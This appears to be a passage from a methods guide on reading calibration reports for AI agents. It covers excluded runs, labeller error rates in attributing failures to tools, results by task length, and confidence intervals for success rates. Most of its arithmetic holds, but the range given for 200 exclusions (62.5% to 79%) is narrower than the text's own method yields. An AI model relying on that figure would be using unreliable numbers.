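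To judge the effect of exclusions, a reader needs to know how many runs started. Depending on how the 20 excluded runs in the sample would have ended, system success could be anywhere from 73.5% to 75.5%. With 200 exclusions, the range would be 62.5% to 79%, which is too wide to support any claim of good calibration. *ETA* (2026), a study of agents in simulated physical environments, lists infrastructure failure as one of the ways an episode can end, which makes such runs harder to lose track of.

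If a report omits the labeller's error rates for attributing failures, any figure it gives for working-tool success is doubtful. Taken at face value, the labels in the sample give 82.7%, which makes the agent look 3 points overconfident. If the labeller had caught only half of the tool-caused failures and never wrongly blamed a tool, the true figure would be 90.4% and the agent would be 4 points underconfident. Readers who don't know the error rates should rely on system success instead.

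In the sample, the gap on long tasks is twice the overall gap. If results are not reported by task length, someone who plans to use the agent for long tasks should not assume that the overall gap applies to those tasks.

Missing intervals are the easiest to replace. For a success rate $p$ over $n$ independent runs, the 95% interval extends at least $2\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ either way. This is about 3 percentage points for the 1,000 runs in the sample, but 12 for a report with 50 runs. Fifty runs are therefore too few to distinguish this agent from one that is 10 points overconfident.
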